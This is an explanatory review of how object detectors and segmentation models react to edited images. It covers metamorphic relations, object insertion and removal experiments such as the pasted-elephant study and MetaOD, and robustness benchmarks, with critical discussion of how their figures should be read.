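# How Object Detectors and Segmentation Models Respond to Object Edits and Appearance Edits in Images

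## How edited images are used to test detectors and segmenters

Object detection and image segmentation are basic tasks in computer vision. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds in an image, while a segmentation model labels the image pixel by pixel. Driver-assistance systems, robots, surveillance cameras and medical imaging software use such models.

Developers usually evaluate detectors and segmenters on hand-labelled photographs, measuring how well the outputs agree with the labels. The score gives little information about which features of the picture the model relied on. Buses tend to be large and boxy, to be on roads and to have people near them, so a detector could rely on any of these features and still score well on ordinary photographs. One way to separate the effects of these features is to start from a single photograph, the *seed image*, change one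 thing in it, and compare the model's outputs before and after. The edit may change which objects are present and where they are, or only how an object looks.

### What the models return

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) represents a detector's output as a list of triples, each containing a box, a class label and a confidence score. The user picks a confidence threshold and ignores every entry below it. A semantic segmentation model gives each pixel a class label but does not separate individual objects, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder form one region labeled "person". An instance segmentation model outputs a separate mask for each person. If an editor removes one person from the image, the detector and the instance segmenter should each output one fewer object, while the semantic segmenter should only output a smaller "person" region.

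Detectors come in three families, commonly called two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) labels them proposal-based, grid-based and query-based, respectively.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that probably contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. R-CNN ran a convolutional neural network (a network that slides small learned filters over the image) separately on every region. Fast R-CNN ran the network once over the whole image and took each region's features from the feature map, and Faster R-CNN also used the network to propose the regions. Faster R-CNN is still the usual baseline in robustness studies.

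One-stage detectors skip the region-proposal step. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), YOLO divides the image into a coarse grid and, in a single pass, predicts a fixed number of boxes with labels and scores for each cell. SSD does the same at several resolutions, using coarse feature maps to detect large objects and fine ones to detect small objects.

Both designs tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one object, and non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It keeps the box with the highest confidence score and sets the score of any other box to zero if the overlap between them reaches a fixed limit. *YOLO26* (2026) gives this rule as a formula. If an editor pastes a second bus close behind the first, the network may produce boxes for both, but the detector may still report only one because the two boxes overlap too much.

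Transformer detectors don't need a separate clean-up step to remove duplicate boxes. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced one such model, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. It has a fixed number of learned slots, called object queries, and each produces either one box or the answer "no object". Each slot draws on the whole image and on all the other slots. During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, which discourages duplicates. Some recent one-stage models have also dropped the clean-up step, but Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still rely on it.

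Detectors that aren't transformers may also be sensitive to an object's surroundings. Since Fast R-CNN, two-stage detectors have taken a region's features from a map of the entire image, so those features already carry some information about what lies around the region. Only experiments can show how much a given model uses that information.

### How studies score the outputs

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes or masks share, divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels that match exactly have an IoU of 1. If one is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU falls to 0.67.

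An evaluator counts a predicted box as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a labelled box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

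*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) describes how scoring conventions differ between datasets. Results on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller dataset, are usually reported as AP at an IoU of 0.5, or AP50. Results on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, are usually reported as AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box above would pass at four of those thresholds. Papers on COCO often write "AP" for a figure that is already a mean over classes.

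Semantic segmentation is usually scored by mIoU, which is the IoU between the pixels the model assigns to a class and the pixels that truly belong to it, averaged over classes. Suppose an image has 9,900 pixels of road and 100 pixels of pedestrian, and a model labels everything as road. It gets 99% of the pixels right, but its IoU is 0.99 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its mIoU is just under 0.5. Small classes therefore count for much more than their share of the pixels.

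### Object-level and appearance-level edits

An object-level edit inserts, removes, moves, resizes or rotates an object. An appearance-level edit changes colour, texture, material or style but leaves every object's identity, outline and position unchanged. The context of the object being judged is everything else in the image, including other objects, the background and the layout. Four kinds of edit are hard to classify as object-level or appearance-level.

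*Material.* Changing a bus from painted metal to wood without changing its outline is an appearance-level edit. In practice, changing an object's material tends to change its shape too. For example, *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes pictures of origami, toys and sculptures as a domain in which material changes, but a folded paper dog also has a different outline from a real one.

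*Rotation.* Rotating a single object changes its orientation relative to the ground but not its surface, so it is an object-level edit. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) treats rotation, resizing and moving as changes to the object's context. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (Wildandyawan and Nishi, 2020) lists rotation, along with blur and noise, as an attribute of the image. It used images of single digits, where rotating the object is nearly the same as rotating the whole image.

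*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) classifies size as a geometric attribute, separate from appearance. But shrinking an object also leaves it with fewer pixels and less visible texture. If a model then misses the object, the cause may be either the unexpected size or the missing surface detail.

Replacing the background leaves the objects unchanged but may change most of the pixels in the image. This edit is best grouped with moving an object, since both change the relation between an object and its surroundings.

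Other papers divide edits differently. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey of image generators, uses "content-level" editing for changes to objects and scene context, and "expression-level" editing for changes to style, lighting, texture and geometric arrangement. Under this scheme, a person moved across the street could fall in the same group as a recoloured bus. Figures for "appearance robustness" from two papers may therefore cover different edits, which is worth checking before comparing them.

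### The missing oracle, and relations in its place

A test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. For images, the oracle is normally a person who draws boxes or traces outlines around objects, and every edited image would need that work again.

Software testers had faced this difficulty long before. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method of that name for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. Nobody can easily confirm that a path through a large network is the shortest, but if the links run both ways, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. A tester can run the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, there is a bug, even though the right answer remains unknown. *Constrained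 Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses the example of the sine function, where sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*) even if neither value is known. A rule like this, which specifies how the input changes and how the output should change or stay the same in response, is called a metamorphic relation.

Now take a street scene with a bus and two people, in which a detector finds all three.

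- Recolour the bus from red to green. Nothing in the output should change: three boxes, with the same labels in the same places.
- Insert a dog on an empty stretch of pavement. The output should gain one detection, the dog, and keep the other three.
- Remove one person and fill the gap with plausible background. That person's box should go, and the bus and the other person should stay.

A semantic segmenter should produce the same label map after the first edit. After the second, the labels for a patch of pixels should change from pavement to dog, and after the third, they should change from person to whatever the editor painted there.

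These tests need no human label for the edited image, but they must allow for small differences in output. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) uses relations for both insertion and deletion to test systems that pool sensor readings from several vehicles. It reports that requiring exactly equal outputs raises many false alarms, because boxes shift slightly from one run to the next. Testers therefore match boxes by label and IoU. Some also narrow the relation. Wang's tool MetaOD, for example, inserts an object and then compares detections only for the rest of the scene.

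A relation is also weaker than an oracle. If the detector misses the second person both before and after the bus changes colour, the outputs agree and the test passes. When the outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the relation does not show which. For example, if the detector reports a bench only before the dog is added, that original detection may have been the error.

The relation can also be wrong. Expecting the output to stay the same after recolouring is reasonable for buses, but not for a detector that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones. Removing a person who stood in front of a bus uncovers more of the bus, so the bus's box may correctly grow. Wildandyawan and Nishi made 3,906 new images by lengthening the strokes of printed digits, kept the original labels, and found that three classifiers misread about 39% of them. Some of the stretched digits may no longer have matched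 their labels, in which case part of the 39% reflects a faulty relation rather than classifier errors.

### Two meanings of mutation testing

Papers in this area often call an edited image a mutant, but the word has an older meaning in software testing. Classical mutation testing evaluates a set of tests by planting faults in the program and leaving the tests unchanged. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a mutant as a modified version of the program, which a test "kills" if it shows a difference in behaviour. A good test suite kills many mutants.

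*DeepMutation* (2018) extended mutation testing to neural networks by injecting faults either into the training data and training program or directly into the trained model. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) groups later tools in the same way, by whether they apply mutations before or after training.

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests object detectors in three robots: one removes stickers from laptops, one takes laptops apart and one detects human faces. It compares each detector's output, object by object, with the output of mutants, which are copies of the detector in which random parts of the network switch off while it runs. Two detections match if their labels agree and their IoU exceeds 0.5. A detection by the original with no match in the mutant's output is a miss, and a detection by the mutant with no match in the original's output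 is a ghost.

On the face detectors, counting by object distinguished the three test suites more clearly than scoring by image. The image-level score, which checks only whether at least one image in a suite exposes a mutant, was 1.000 for all three. The share of objects missed was 0.499, 0.320 and 0.192 for one of the two detectors. The suites held 1,416, 309 and 88 images, so a score that needs only one such image was likely to reach its maximum. The definitions of match, miss and ghost also apply directly to comparing a seed image with its edited version.

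That comparison uses "mutation" in the second sense, in which the image is changed to test a fixed model. Wang uses "object-level mutations" in this sense, which also applies to the edits described above. Which sense applies depends on what is being tested. *COMET* (2022) mutates neural networks, but does so to test the software libraries that run them, so the altered network is the test input.

### What a changed output shows

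Edited-image tests run a model *f* on a seed image *x* and an edited version *x′*. If the images differ only in the edit, and *f*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x′*), then the model's output depends on something the edit changed. The whole method relies on this inference, which is easy to overinterpret.

A change in a detector's output after an edit does not show which part of the edit caused it. Inserting a dog adds fur-coloured pixels, a new outline and perhaps a shadow. It also hides a piece of pavement, raises the number of objects in the scene, and puts a dog next to a bus. If the detector then stops detecting one of the people, any of these changes may be the cause. Recolouring has the same problem, because a bus changed from red to grey also stands out less against the road. To separate the possible causes, a tester needs further edits that make some of these changes but not others.

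The condition that only the edit differs is also hard to meet. In *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026), three image generators replaced a red bus with a yellow taxi but also changed shadows, reflections, texture and even viewpoint outside the intended region, a problem called edit leakage. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found a less visible form. A common type of generative editor compresses and rebuilds the entire picture, which subtly changes fine detail even outside the edited region. Their finding concerns software that detects AI-generated images and does not establish whether object detectors react to the same changes. The usual safeguard is a sham edit, which runs the same editing process without the change of interest.

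An unchanged output is even weaker evidence, because the detector's confidence can fall sharply without changing the output. Suppose that recolouring a bus lowers the detector's confidence in it from 0.90 to 0.35. At the threshold of 0.25 that Zlotnikov and colleagues use, the detector still reports the bus and the test records no change, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a detection that falls from 0.26 to 0.24 is dropped at the lower threshold even though its score has barely changed. Recording the confidence scores helps with both problems.

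A model may depend on a feature even if its score stays steady when that feature is edited. For example, if a model uses both colour and shape but can detect an object from either one, editing only the colour will not reveal that it uses colour. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that AP, as an average, can also hide a substantial rise in the number of objects a detector misses.

### Whole-image corruptions and natural shifts

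Most of what researchers know about detector robustness comes from benchmarks that change many things at once. Michaelis and colleagues built COCO-C by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to COCO images, each at five levels of severity. They average a detector's performance over all corruptions and severities, then divide by its performance on the clean images. A standard Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 AP on clean images to an average of 18.2 on corrupted ones, keeping about half its performance. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, the same kind of model kept a third.

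COCO-O goes further from the original photographs. Mao and colleagues gathered 6,782 pictures from the internet in six domains: weather, painting, handmade objects, cartoon, tattoo and sketch. A Faster R-CNN that scored 37.4 mAP on COCO averaged 16.4 on these, with 25.1 on weather and 9.8 on sketches. The researchers avoided synthetic images because synthesis leaves artefacts and cannot easily give an object a new pose or shape, which is a fair objection to edited images.

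COCO-C and COCO-O don't show which change in an image causes a detector's performance to drop. Each corrupted image in COCO-C has a seed image, but fog or blur affects the objects and the background together. COCO-O has no seed images, since a cartoon street is a different street, with different objects in different places. Even its weather domain, which Mao and colleagues describe as a shift in appearance only, includes bicycles half buried in snow. Zlotnikov and colleagues also criticize both benchmarks for varying object appearance, scene composition and background together.

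In both studies, robustness depended mostly on the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. In COCO-C, Faster R-CNN kept nearly 57% of its performance with a larger backbone, up from 50%, while more elaborate later stages left the figure at about 50%. In COCO-O, changing only the backbone added 8.5 mAP. Neither result shows which features the better backbones extract.

The comparison of architectures in COCO-O has the same limitation. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of older detectors, used it to predict each model's COCO-O score from its COCO score, and measured the difference between the predicted and actual scores. DETR scored 1.8 points below its prediction, and Faster R-CNN only 0.4 points below. DETR may rely more on the surrounding scene, which its design lets every prediction use. It could equally be more sensitive to how the objects themselves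 look. A painting of a street changes both the scene and the objects, so the COCO-O scores are consistent with either explanation.

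## Inserting an object and watching the rest of the scene

When an editor adds an object to an empty part of a photograph, the pixels of every other object stay the same, so the detections of those objects should not change. Some insertion studies check only whether the model detects the new object. Others also compare detections of the existing objects before and after the edit, where a change is harder to explain.

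### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into a photograph of a living room. They slid it around the room and ran a Faster R-CNN at each position. In several positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled it a chair. Detections in the rest of the room changed too. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch. Some of the affected objects did not overlap the elephant.

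For a less contrived test, the researchers drew random pairs of images from COCO's validation set. They copied an object from one image to the other along its labelled outline, without blending the border, and moved it in steps of 10 pixels. A typical pair produced about a thousand edited images. They tested five detectors that scored from 21 to 43 mAP on COCO. In one photograph, the strongest detector found two hot dogs on a table. When a pasted keyboard partly covered one hot dog, the detector labelled that hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. When the keyboard was elsewhere in the image, it labelled a hot dog as a teddy bear.

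Few training images show a keyboard among hot dogs, so the odd pairing might have caused the errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also copied objects to a new place within the same image, and errors still appeared. In one case, a detector labeled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote".

To estimate how common such changes are, they took 29 images and moved an object across each in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the boxes in the edited image with boxes of the same class in the seed image and added up the IoUs of the pairs. They divided the sum by the number of detections in whichever image had more, not counting one detection for the inserted object. An unchanged output scores 1. If the detector loses one of five objects and leaves the other four boxes unchanged, the score is 0.8. A position counts as affected when its score falls below a threshold, and the table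 shows the share of affected positions at five thresholds.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Inserted object covers at most 20% of any detected object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Inserted object covers no detected object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Much of the effect clearly comes from the inserted object covering other objects. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate falls from 20.6% over all positions to 4.5% where the inserted object covers nothing, and this remaining 4.5% is the non-local effect. The much higher figures in the last column include trivial changes, because a 100-pixel box that shifts sideways by one pixel has an IoU of only 0.98 with its old position.

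The 4.5% is hard to interpret because the threshold is defined in two ways. Under the formula, a scene with four detections could lose two and still count as unaffected at a threshold of 0.5. The caption of the original table defines the threshold as the overlap two boxes need in order to match, and under that definition a scene that lost a single object would count as affected. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since two positions 5 pixels apart give nearly the same image. The results show that non-local changes happen, but 29 scenes are too few to estimate how often they happen in general.

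### How an insertion could change a distant detection

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed six possible causes, several of which could act together.

Partial occlusion is the most direct explanation. The keyboard hides part of a hot dog, and the visible part looks more like a sandwich. Occlusion alone can only affect objects that the inserted object overlaps.

Pasting also leaves an abrupt border around the object. Such borders are rare in ordinary photographs, so a detector trained on those photographs may respond to them unpredictably. If the border causes the failure, it is an artifact of the editing method, and a real elephant in the same spot would not produce it.

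Pooling could explain why the detector finds the elephant in some positions and misses it in others. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping one value from each small block of neighbouring values. Shifting an object by a few pixels changes which of its features share a block, and therefore which are kept. The cup in the living room never moved, so pooling alone does not explain why the detector stopped finding it.

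The detector may also have learned which objects often appear together. In one edited image, a detector reported a person near the pasted keyboard. Training photographs often show people with keyboards, so the keyboard could have raised the score for "person" in an ambiguous region. An elephant might lower the score for a cup if the two never appear together in training.

Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes, can spread the effect of a local change to boxes elsewhere in the image. Suppose a detector has three candidate boxes, A, B and C, in descending order of confidence. B overlaps both A and C, but A and C don't overlap each other. Normally A suppresses B, and the detector reports A and C. If an inserted object covers part of A and lowers its score below B's, B suppresses both A and C. C disappears even though the inserted object is not near it. This effect requires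 a crowded scene, and it cannot occur in detectors without a suppression step, such as DETR.

The researchers favour feature interference as the explanation. A detector classifies an object from features computed over a rectangular region, which almost always includes some background. Each feature also depends on a patch of the image around it, called its receptive field, which can extend well beyond the rectangle. Features of an inserted object can therefore mix with those of its neighbours before the detector classifies anything. On this account, some of the apparent effects of occlusion and context are special cases of the same mixing.

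They illustrated interference with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, labelled as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged. When they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label changed to "cat", so those pixels had caused the error. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog", which shows that pixels outside the box can also affect the label. The test demonstrates interference in one image, but it doesn't show that interference caused the changes in the living room. A cat on a black or noisy background is also very unlike a training photograph.

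Additional tests could separate some of these causes. A tester can save the candidate boxes before the suppression step and compare the score of the cup's box with and without the elephant. If the score is the same, the suppression step removed the box, and if the score is lower with the elephant, the cause lies earlier in the network. Replacing the elephant with a plain shape of the same size and brightness would show whether it matters that the inserted object is an elephant.

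### How MetaOD searches for failures

MetaOD, which Wang described in 2019 and published with Su in 2020, made object insertion an automatic test on a much larger scale. It builds a pool of objects cut out of photographs by an instance segmentation model. For each seed image, it selects objects from the pool by comparing image hashes, short fingerprints that are similar for images that look alike. It resizes the chosen object and pastes it near an existing object, but not over it.

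After that, it moves the object and tests again. The search imitates delta debugging, a technique in which programmers repeatedly cut down an input to isolate the part that triggers a bug. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, describe MetaOD's version as moving the inserted object gradually closer to an existing one to find where detection fails. (Their first author is a different Wang.)

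The metamorphic relation can be written as an equation. Let *D*(*x*) be the set of detections on the seed image, *D*(*x′*) the set on the edited image, and *D*ₒ(*x′*) the detections in the edited image that belong to the inserted object *o*. The relation requires

*D*(*x′*) \ *D*ₒ(*x′*) = *D*(*x*),

where the backslash means "without". MetaOD flags any edited image for which the two sides differ.

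Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained models. MetaOD flagged 38,345 of 292,206 edited images (13.1%), and rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. Relocated images made up 9,386 of the flagged images, or 24.5%. The paper instead reports 32.4%, which matches the ratio of relocated images to the other 28,959 flagged images.

These rates apply to insertions that the tool placed where failures were likely. In a pilot experiment, inserting objects near an existing object produced 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions. This difference is consistent with feature interference, since an object's receptive fields are more likely to include a close neighbour than a distant one. The difference also means that the 13.1% rate overstates how often a randomly placed object would disturb a detector.

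### When a flagged image is an error

MetaOD treats the detector's output on the seed image as correct, although a mismatch does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. It flags an image even when a false detection disappears after the insertion, or when the detector finds a person it had missed. The 38,345 flagged images are therefore inconsistencies, and an unknown share of them are corrections. To count harmful failures, a developer needs to know whether the detector lost a real object, gained a false one or corrected an earlier error.

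For each insertion, *ObjTest*, a code package for testing YOLOv5 with object-level edits, saves the edited image with a new label file, so the tester can score the detector against labels instead of its earlier output. This requires images that already have labels, such as those in COCO, whereas MetaOD can use any photograph.

The relation also depends on deciding which detections belong to the inserted object. A detector might place two boxes on a pasted elephant, labelled "elephant" and "chair". If only one is excluded, the other would look like a new error elsewhere in the scene, but excluding every box that overlaps the elephant could hide a real error on the sofa behind it.

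The results depend just as much on how closely the boxes must match. In the elephant experiments, the share of affected positions without any occlusion ranged from 2.4% to 22.4% depending on that threshold, so it makes little sense to compare MetaOD's 13.1% directly with any one of those figures.

The relation compares the edited image only with the unedited seed. It includes no control insertion, such as a cut-out of plain road pasted in the same place. The 13.1% therefore combines the effect of adding an object with any effect of the pasting itself.

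### Repeating the test, and retraining on the failures

Wang and colleagues adapted MetaOD's method to a version of YOLO that runs with random parts of the network switched off to estimate its uncertainty. They took one existing object at a time, the base object, and pasted others around it at five distances, avoiding overlap where possible. They measured distance from the part of the image that most influenced the detector's prediction, as shown by a heat map, rather than from the base object's box. They could make 500 edited images for each base object, 100 at each distance.

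Their choice of base objects removes one weakness of MetaOD's oracle. They multiplied the detector's confidence by the IoU between its box and the labelled box, and kept only the objects that scored above 0.7, which left 183,361 objects from COCO. Every test therefore starts from a detection that agrees with a human label, so losing that detection is a real error.

As expected, objects with high scores rarely failed. Surprisingly, objects for which the model reported low uncertainty failed more often than those with high uncertainty. A developer who used the model's uncertainty to decide which objects to test would therefore choose the ones that fail less often. However, few objects had both high uncertainty and a high score, so some of the failure rates in this comparison are unreliable.

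The researchers then retrained the model on edited images. Before retraining, an average of 14.2% of insertions caused a failure. That average covers only data that had already failed the test, so it isn't an estimate for COCO as a whole. Retraining with three objects inserted at positions that had caused failures lowered the rate to 10.3%. With three objects at random positions, the rate was 14.1%, and with five it was 16.5%. The position of the inserted objects therefore mattered more than the extra training images.

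Even in the best case, 26.2% of the objects failed more often after retraining than before. The second round of tests also used the objects whose failures had supplied the training images, so the model may have partly learned those particular scenes.

MetaOD's own retraining experiment measured general accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model became less sensitive to insertions. Training on flagged images raised the model's mAP from 9.3 to 10.5, a relative gain of about 13% from a low starting point. Adding objects to training images also gives a detector more examples to learn from, which could improve its accuracy by itself. Testing whether the flagged images helped beyond that would require a comparison with training on an equal number of edited images that had passed the test.

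### Does the inserted object have to look real?

A common objection to all these tests is that pasted objects look fake. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* argues that a failure on an unrealistic image may not reflect a detector's real ability. It therefore reconstructs vehicles in 3D from real photographs and places them in empty parts of a scene, using the scene's vanishing point to get the perspective right.

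The objection matters more for some purposes than for others. If inserting an elephant makes the detector miss a distant cup, the detector's output for the cup depends on pixels far from it, however fake the elephant looks. Realism matters when a tester wants to predict how often the detector will fail in use, because an effect that requires an unblended border may never occur on a real road.

In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a program called TrashFuzz to move ordinary roadside objects around in driving scenarios, within road design guidelines, and search for placements that cause a self-driving system to misjudge its surroundings. Some placements led the system to mistake the colour of a traffic light, so an ordinary object can disturb the perception of something else even without the artificial border of a cut-out. Because TrashFuzz searches for the worst placements,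 its results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

*MObI* (2025), by contrast, offers some evidence that detections of untouched objects can stay stable. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace an object in a driving scene with a new version of the same object, based on a reference picture taken at a different time. Across 372 replaced objects, a detector that combines camera and lidar data gave slightly lower confidence scores to the edited objects. In an example scene, the boxes of untouched objects stayed almost the same. Because the object's identity and position don't change, the edit mainly tests the effect of the generator itself. The lidar data may also make the detector more stable than a camera-only system.

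The researchers also scored the edited objects separately, because errors on one object per image barely change mAP for the whole scene. Failing to detect a single neighbouring object in a crowded street would change it just as little.

### Open-vocabulary detectors on street scenes

The detectors in the elephant and MetaOD experiments are now old, and many newer ones are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes instead of a fixed list of classes. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested four of these and a Faster R-CNN in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* They started from 179 street photographs with one labelled obstacle each and used a diffusion model to replace the obstacle with something strange. Their prompts combined up to four random dictionary words. After removing failed attempts, they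 had 3,539 edited images.

The best model, Grounding DINO, detected generated obstacles almost as well as real ones. With the prompt "object", it missed 14% of the real obstacles and 16% of the generated ones. Changing the prompt to "something on the street" made a much larger difference, raising the miss rate to 44% for real obstacles and 54% for generated ones.

Grounding DINO's AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, fell from 0.55 on real objects to 0.20 on generated ones, but the area under its precision-recall curve at the looser threshold of 0.5 stayed at about 0.65. Mütze and colleagues suggest the drop in AP may reflect a lack of realism. A simpler explanation is that the labels no longer fit, because the researchers kept the original obstacle's box as the correct answer and a generated object need not fill that box exactly. In a related experiment, they had to lower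 the IoU threshold to 0.1 because the generated objects were smaller than their boxes.

Next, the researchers tested the effect of position. They made 2,000 copies of each selected scene and generated an object at a random place on the road in each copy. The misses clustered in particular areas, which differed between scenes, prompts and models. Clusters also appeared when every object was a robot. The researchers conclude that location matters more than what the object is.

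This resembles the elephant that went undetected at some positions in the living room, but the evidence is weaker in one respect. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved the same pixels from place to place, whereas a diffusion model draws a new robot each time and adapts it to the surrounding road. It may draw smaller or fainter robots in some areas than in others, and the clusters could partly reflect those differences.

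Mütze and colleagues also ran controls to find out what makes Grounding DINO report an inserted object. They pasted plain white or grey ovals over the obstacles, covered some obstacles with patches copied from the road, and kept a few images in which the generator had drawn only background. The table compares these with real and generated objects, all with the prompt "object on the street".

| Content at the obstacle's position | Detected | Share |
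|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | 162 of 179 | 91% |
| Generated object | 2,605 of 3,539 | 74% |
| White oval | 175 of 179 | 98% |
| Grey oval | 162 of 179 | 91% |
| Patch of road | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| Generated background only | 0 of 21 | 0% |

Grounding DINO detected a blank white oval more often than a generated object. Evidently, a shape doesn't have to be recognizable for the model to detect it, at least with such a general prompt. These detections aren't necessarily mistakes, because a white disc lying in the road would be an object on the street.

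The road patches also had sharp borders, but the detector produced a detection for only one of the 16, so a sharp border alone seems to matter less than contrast with the surroundings. The images with generated background suggest that traces left by the diffusion model don't trigger detections either. Both samples are small, though. With no detections in 21 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%.

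These controls address only the inserted content. To test two of the explanations for the elephant's effect, its pasted edges and its identity, researchers could paste the same ovals and road patches into a scene and compare the detections for the other objects.

The published counts give a rough picture of the rest of the image. Faster R-CNN produced about 3.8 false detections per image on the original photographs and 11.4 on the edited ones, although only the obstacle had been replaced. Grounding DINO's count, with the prompt "object on the street", fell slightly from 11.4 to 9.5. Many of these "false" detections must be real things that the dataset doesn't label. Faster R-CNN's increase could come from extra boxes on the strange object itself or from changes elsewhere, and the totals don't show which.

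### Insertion tests for segmentation models

For semantic segmentation, the corresponding test would compare the label maps pixel by pixel outside the inserted object's mask. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with a method called GenVal, but it tested whether a segmenter becomes less certain when an image contains an object of a class absent from its training data.

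Researchers inserted 42 kinds of object, including bathtubs, arcade machines and zebras, into Cityscapes street scenes. A diffusion model drew each object inside a box, using a slightly larger crop to match the surroundings, and another model traced the object's outline. The researchers then ran 40 segmenters trained only on Cityscapes.

A segmenter must give every pixel one of its known labels, so it cannot label an inserted bathtub correctly if "bathtub" is not one of them. It can spread its probability over several labels, and the researchers measured that spread as entropy. Across the 40 models, those with higher entropy on the inserted objects also tended to have higher entropy on unknown objects in real photographs, with a correlation of 0.94.

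They also compared how well each model's uncertainty separated unknown objects from the rest of the image. The correlations with results on real photographs were around 0.8 for 656 images hand-picked for realism, and somewhat lower for the full set of 23,040 images. Realism mattered less for training a separate model to detect unknown objects, where generated objects worked about as well as simple cut-outs from COCO.

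As a control, Loiseau and colleagues inserted cars, a class the segmenters knew. If traces of the editing had caused the uncertainty, inserted cars should have raised it too, but the models responded to them much as they did to real cars. This makes it unlikely that the generator's traces explain the response to zebras and bathtubs.

The correlations show that inserted objects can be used to rank segmenters by how they respond to unfamiliar objects, but not whether a zebra on the road changes the labels of the pavement or of a pedestrian further away. The separation scores include pixels outside the object, but they don't compare those pixels with the same pixels in the seed image. They therefore can't distinguish a model that was already uncertain about the pavement from one that became uncertain because of the zebra.

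That comparison would require changing or clarifying one step of the method. After pasting the object back, the researchers add noise and use the diffusion model to remove it, which smooths over visible seams. This step covers the whole image according to the main text, but only the inserted area according to the appendix. If it covers the whole image, it also changes the pavement's pixels, so a new label on the pavement could result from either that change or the inserted object.

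## Removing or masking objects

Deleting an object from an image lets a tester check whether the model still reports that object and whether its outputs for the remaining objects change.

Suppose an editor erases the keyboard from a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a mouse. If the detector still draws a box where the keyboard was, this suggests that it inferred the keyboard from its surroundings or from something the editor left behind. If the mouse's box disappears, the model probably used the keyboard to recognize the mouse. Removal avoids the unusual scenes that insertion tests can create, such as an elephant in a living room, because a desk without a keyboard is ordinary. But the editor has to fill the gap, and the choice of fill affects the results.

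### Hiding one class at a time

In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) made 80 copies of 5,000 COCO images, one copy for each object class. In each copy, they painted every object of one class grey within its labelled outline, except where an object of another class overlapped it. They ran Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 on every copy and compared each class's AP with its AP on the original images.

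The captions of their results describe the percentages as drops in accuracy, but they must be the share of AP that the detector kept. For the class "bear", Faster R-CNN's figure is 0.1% with bears hidden and 101.1% with dogs hidden. If these were drops, hiding every bear would have barely affected bear detection, and hiding dogs would have reduced its AP by more than 100%, which is impossible.

| Class and detector | AP on original images | AP kept with people hidden | AP kept with the class itself hidden |
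|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard, Faster R-CNN | 0.305 | 34.8% | not listed |
| Snowboard, YOLOv2 | 0.164 | 60.0% | 87.7% |
| Toothbrush, Faster R-CNN | 0.149 | 48.6% | 59.8% |
| Toothbrush, YOLOv2 | 0.060 | 22.1% | 58.0% |
| Kite, Faster R-CNN | 0.356 | 63.4% | 59.1% |

Hiding people lowered Faster R-CNN's AP for snowboards from 0.305 to about 0.11. Such a large drop was unusual. Among the ten classes that each detector found most accurately, such as bears, buses and trains, hiding any other class changed AP by less than 4%. The one exception was frisbees, for which Faster R-CNN kept 84.4% of its AP when people were hidden.

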